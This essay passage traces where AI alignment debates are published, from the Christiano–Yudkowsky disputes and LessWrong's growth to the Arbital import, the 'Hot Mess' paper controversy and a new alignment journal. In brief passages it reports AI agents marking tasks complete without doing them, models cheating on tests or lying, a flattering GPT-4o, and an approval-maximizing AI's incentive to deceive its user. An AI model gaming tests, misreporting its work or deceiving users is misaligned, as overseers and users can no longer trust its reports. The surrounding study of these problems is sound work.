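The breeding argument came up again in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong essay that mentions Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The essay doesn't mention Christiano or the tigers. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's internal settings during training. The essay argues that this is like breeding because people choose what to reward, but better because it adjusts every setting in response to each example, while a breeder has to wait for lucky mutations. It also argues that training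 can give a model complicated ideas that no dog has in its genes, such as what humans would want from a companion. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with better owners.

Another commenter defended the evolution analogy, arguing that humans moved from a narrow environment into one with far more options, where they could satisfy their desires in ways evolution had never tested, and that a powerful AI would do the same. This is close to what MIRI had told Christiano by 2019. The objection and the reply had been public for more than six years. Neither side had changed its mind, and people were still reinventing both arguments, so the debate on this question was still at the lowest grade.

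### Why the argument stayed open

A single dispute can't show how much a shared site speeds up agreement, because nobody can rerun those years without the Forum. The main subject of Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate also changed, from iterated amplification before 2018 to the speed of AI progress in 2021, and the most intensive part of the later debate took place in a private chat. But the case still counts against the idea that scattered writing was the main obstacle to agreement. For seven years or more, both men could publish where the other would see it, and they settled only some small questions.

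Much of the difficulty lay in writing the arguments down. Yudkowsky took more than three years to answer "Takeoff Speeds", and then did so in something close to a spoken conversation, with other people typing. He published his list of lethalities after several failed attempts to write it. Christiano thought he had explained his own plan too poorly for MIRI to engage with it. A website could not solve this problem, although a patient editor might have helped.

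A lack of evidence also mattered, as the bet shows. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought Christiano was nine times as likely as Yudkowsky to be right about the pace of AI. If Yudkowsky won a bet that provided one bit of evidence, those odds would fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. He would have to win slightly more than three such bets to reach even odds. The one bet they agreed on took more than three years to resolve, and they couldn't find other clear disagreements to bet on at the same time.

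But more evidence alone would not have settled the disagreement. They had the AlphaGo figures, and Christiano corrected his own estimate by several years, yet they still interpreted the case differently. They had different intuitions about which past events resemble the arrival of powerful AI, and about how much a few failed attempts reveal about a problem. These intuitions probably did more than anything else to keep the argument going. They also made the other obstacles worse, because intuitions are hard to write down and even harder to turn into bets.

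Private talk looks like a weaker explanation for the disagreement than it did before 2018, because MIRI published long transcripts of the 2021 chats and the argument went on anyway. Still, people kept returning to private conversation when writing was too slow. In the thread about tigers, one of the book's defenders complained of "the limited bandwith of text" and offered to send the critic a link to schedule a call.

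## Where alignment arguments are published now, 2022 to 2026

LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in previous years, according to a fundraising appeal published that December by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In November, the site had 748 posts, about 25 a day. More than a quarter came from a residency in Berkeley whose 41 participants had to publish something every day.

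Hardly anyone can read that much. The appeal's author read LessWrong for about two hours a day and still found the front page's list of recent discussion didn't show the right things. The team therefore built a feed meant to show each reader what they want to see. This probably helps people find posts they like, but it weakens the shared reading Salamon wanted in 2016, because regulars can no longer assume they saw the same front page.

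Submissions to the site more than tripled in 2025, and many broke the rules on AI-generated text. Rejections jumped in March, which Lightcone attributed to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users, presumably convincing some of them that they had solved alignment. New tools cut the moderators' processing time by about 40%. If that means the time per submission, handling three times as many submissions would still take about 1.8 times as long. A busy moderator or an automated detector could now mistake the first post of a newcomer like Marta, the statistician with no contacts in Berkeley, for AI-generated text.

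The Forum's FAQ still gives the 2021 estimate of 50 to 100 members, and Lightcone's traffic figures cover LessWrong as a whole. But Lightcone assessed progress toward the Forum's original purpose, which was to let people learn the field without talking to a few core researchers. It estimated that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours with public material to understand alignment and contribute to it, if that was possible at all, and that by 2020 many people could do so in 20 to 30 hours. These are rough figures from an organization asking for money. Lightcone also quoted Rohin Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

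Depending on one organization is also risky. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, though it promised to find a home for LessWrong's content. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155.

### What a Forum reader still misses

People are still arguing about Christiano's early proposals. In March 2026, *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* tried to defend his proposal for approval-directed agents separately from his iterated distillation and amplification (IDA, also called iterated amplification). The post says that IDA will never produce a superintelligent AI, but that approval-directed agents have some promise.

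An AI that tries to maximize a person's approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. An approval-directed agent avoids this by judging each plan by what the person, as they are now, would think of it. Most people would object to a plan to brainwash them, so the agent wouldn't carry it out.

The author compares this with pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could pretend to be honest and enjoy Hugh's praise, but when he considers doing so, he imagines Hugh appalled and drops the plan. An AI might work similarly, but two problems remain. Even one person considers millions of plans a year, so the AI would need a learned substitute for its human judge, and the substitute might be wrong. The substitute also couldn't judge ideas that the human doesn't understand. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about the first problem on Arbital ten years earlier, in a discussion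 of whether a genie could safely predict its user's answers. The new post's author admits to having no solution.

The LessWrong copy of *Act-based approval-directed agents* shows eight comments and the Forum copy six. In one of the missing comments, a reader questions the post's premise that IDA is too weak to reach superintelligence. The reader cites an AI model's solution of an open mathematical problem as a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's argument against IDA. As in 2018, people who read only the Forum copy of a promoted post can miss objections to it.

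### Arbital moves to LessWrong

Yudkowsky's side of the argument became easier to find in February 2025, when the LessWrong team and MIRI moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. By then, nobody could register or log in on the old site, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. An independent mirror had preserved much of the text for years, including *Act based agents*, but it lacked many of Arbital's features.

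*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* lists what came across:

| Arbital feature | On LessWrong since 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lenses, or alternative versions of a page | Tabs on the page, which users can also add to LessWrong's own wiki |
| Summaries | Previews that appear when a reader hovers over a link, with more than one version if someone writes them |
| Claims | Restored, using a similar prediction feature that LessWrong once had |
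| Likes | Named votes that decide the order of pages but don't affect anyone's karma |
| Reading paths and prerequisites | Visible on imported pages, but writers can't use them for new ones |

Arbital's founders had wanted the site to choose a sequence of pages for each reader, but LessWrong offers everyone the same sequence. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the LessWrong team picked about twenty pages and ordered them with the help of paid test readers. The selection also includes modern equivalents for some old terms. For example, Yudkowsky's page on a "context disaster" is about what researchers now call misgeneralization, when good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations, so someone searching for the modern word could easily have missed it.

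Lenses may prove more useful for debate than they were on Arbital. A member of the LessWrong team explained that people who want to change a wiki page substantially usually have to overwrite someone else's work, and the first writer then tries to undo the changes. With lenses, they can leave the original alone and write a rival version, which moves to the front if readers prefer it. A critic of one of Yudkowsky's pages could now publish a full alternative beside it, although the team set a high bar for edits to the page itself.

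At least some of the comments survived as well. The argument about genies is on LessWrong, but later comments appear before earlier ones, so readers see Yudkowsky's example of barrels of red and white balls before the claim he was answering. Adding a new comment was also awkward at first. When one user tried to dispute part of an argument about instrumental goals, clicking the comment button hid the article and showed a prompt to discuss the page and propose changes to it. A member of the team agreed that the design needed work, but thought comments on wiki pages should be less prominent because many go out of date.

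The team planned to redirect old Arbital links to the new copies once Yudkowsky approved, which it hoped would take a few weeks. The redirects would keep a decade of links to these pages working. The imported pages, now on LessWrong, include the one where alexei and Eric B (Andreev and Bruylant) proposed Arbital as the new home for LessWrong's conversation. Andreev had guessed that LessWrong would become an archive.

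### Laboratories, newsletters and X

While the LessWrong team was bringing old material together, researchers were publishing new work in more places. Anthropic has an alignment blog, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, published *Alignment is not solved* in his own Substack newsletter in January 2026. He argued that the problem increasingly looks solvable, even though several earlier models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had cheated on tests or lied.

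*No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, presented Leike's view alongside that of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt thought political will and serious investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. By presenting their views together, Transformer did some of what Rice had done with his wiki, but Leike and Greenblatt might not notice readers' comments on the article.

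Redwood Research also publishes on Substack, where commenters sometimes add evidence. Under one of Greenblatt's posts about misaligned behavior, a reader described related cases from AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on tasks in public. Agents had marked parts of a hacking challenge as complete without doing them, and had used a chess engine in a tournament between agents. Another reader said he had shared the post on X, where any replies would be separate from the Substack comments.

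Readers do some of the crossposting. Barnett and colleagues, who complained that the safety community had no single text for critics to answer, published their criticism on the website of their company, Mechanize. A reader copied it to the EA Forum because he liked it. The copy gave another user an obvious place to reply, and that user linked to an old idea of Yudkowsky's on LessWrong.

### One paper and its critics

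An argument about a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship shows how these places work together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a system's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. They called variance's share of the error "incoherence". Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees, and one thermometer always reads 25 while another reads 15 half the time and 25 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 25, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1.

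The researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks but not on hard ones, where some were less consistent than smaller models.

RobertM (2026) objected on LessWrong, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the everyday meaning of the word. A thermometer that is never off by more than a thousandth of a degree has an incoherence of 1 if its errors are random, while a rock is perfectly coherent. So a superintelligent AI could score as highly incoherent and still be very good at achieving its goals.

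RobertM also thought the paper's summary emphasized the wrong results. The summary mentioned that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but incoherence fell with size for Google's Gemma 3 models on four of the five groups of questions. He thought the accompanying blog post was worse, and that an AI had written much of it. He let Claude Opus 4.5 make one rebuttal. The paper had argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules) are optimizers. Claude answered that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, but training still finds those.

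One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team was already working on a revision. RobertM had edited his post after a reader corrected some of his remarks about the paper's results.

As with "alignment" and the 99% on Arbital, part of the disagreement came from an ambiguous word. The critics also used "coherent" in more than one sense. One commenter suggested that Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees but is less coherent, in that its parts work together less well. The commenter thought LessWrong's own arguments about AI risk sometimes confused this sense with the ability to coordinate many actions toward a goal.

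The laboratory's blog post now uses the term "error incoherence", calls the link between a model's intelligence and its incoherence "inconsistent", and includes a paragraph on the method's limitations. It still concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The researchers accepted some of the criticism of their wording, but the larger disagreement about superintelligence remained open.

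These were the main moves:

| Move | Where it appeared | What a reader could find from there |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | A preprint server, and later the machine learning conference ICLR | The full method and results |
| The summary | Anthropic's alignment blog, with a thread on X | The paper and its code |
| RobertM's critique | LessWrong | The paper, the blog post and the thread |
| An author's reply | A comment under that critique | The objections and the promise of a revision |
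| A second critique | Another website, with a link post on LessWrong | The paper and RobertM's objections |
| A third critique | LessWrong | The paper's main finding and a proposal to divide it up |
| The revision | Anthropic's alignment blog | The new wording |

The second critique, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, argued that the experiments couldn't establish the paper's conclusion even if its definitions were sound. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the finding about long reasoning but objected that "incoherence" covered several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

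LessWrong readers could follow nearly all of this, because the critics linked to what they were criticizing. Readers of the laboratory's blog can't tell that there was an argument, because the revised post doesn't mention the criticism. RobertM's critique quotes sentences that are no longer in the post, so a newcomer who compares the two may think he misquoted it. Christiano's comment on the Orthogonality Thesis page has the same problem. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference's website still uses "incoherence" without the qualification.

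### A journal after all

Neither the conference's reviewers nor LessWrong's voters gave readers a short, reliable account of what the paper had and hadn't shown. The Alignment Forum's founders had preferred a forum to a journal, partly because posts appear immediately. In *An Alignment Journal* (March 2026), MacKinlay and Riedel announced a journal to fill some of the remaining gaps.

They called peer review in alignment "particularly fragmented". They were most interested in work that needs closer examination than a blog post gets but won't appeal to a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve scores on a standard test. Their first subjects include the theory of agents and formal safety proofs, which are close to what MIRI's forum was for. They planned to pay reviewers and have them write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining whom it is for, what it contributes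 and where readers should be careful. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

The new journal relies on LessWrong for discussion, and the copy of its announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, on its own blog directs readers there to comment. One commenter warned that academics might not feel the announcement was addressed to them because of phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". An editor replied that this was just how the team tended to talk and promised more conventional wording. Hase had worried about the same audience in 2021. A follow-up in April set out tentative policies, and the journal was still looking for founding editors.

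Another journal could also divide readers' attention. In an earlier discussion of the idea, one user preferred that LessWrong and the Forum link to all relevant work, and suggested that LessWrong hire part-time staff to post the links. The job would be dull, but it would directly address the problem of critics and authors publishing on different sites.

### Counting papers and searching them

Safety research has become much more common at machine learning conferences. One count covered all 55,794 papers accepted for the main program at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. An AI model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

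For comparison, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts by August 2021. These figures can't show how alignment writing now divides between forums and papers, because they cover different years, "AI safety" is broader than alignment, and the conference count leaves out preprints and laboratories' blogs. But with the growth in papers, someone who reads only the Forum probably misses much more than they would have in 2018. A recent annual review of technical safety research required going through alignment preprints, all the Forum's posts and a year of posts on X. It collected about 800 links, with time for only about two hours on each entry.

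AI models can do some of this searching. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, they already send hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong. A former quantitative trader who had moved into safety research couldn't find a good way to search for relevant papers, and noticed that useful datasets were often hidden in obscure ones. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how this researcher used Anthropic's model to identify safety papers, summarize them and tag them by subject. The resulting database helped the researcher find datasets for another project, but some papers are certainly missing, especially from 2020 and 2021, according to the EA Forum copy of the post.

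A database of papers is less useful for following an argument. Someone who looked up the "hot mess" paper there could find its claims but not RobertM's objections, which he published as a forum post. An early tool for exploring the cruxes in posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum is closer to what such a reader needs. David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, a project for the public evaluation of research, built the tool and has asked people to tell him if somebody is already doing this better elsewhere.
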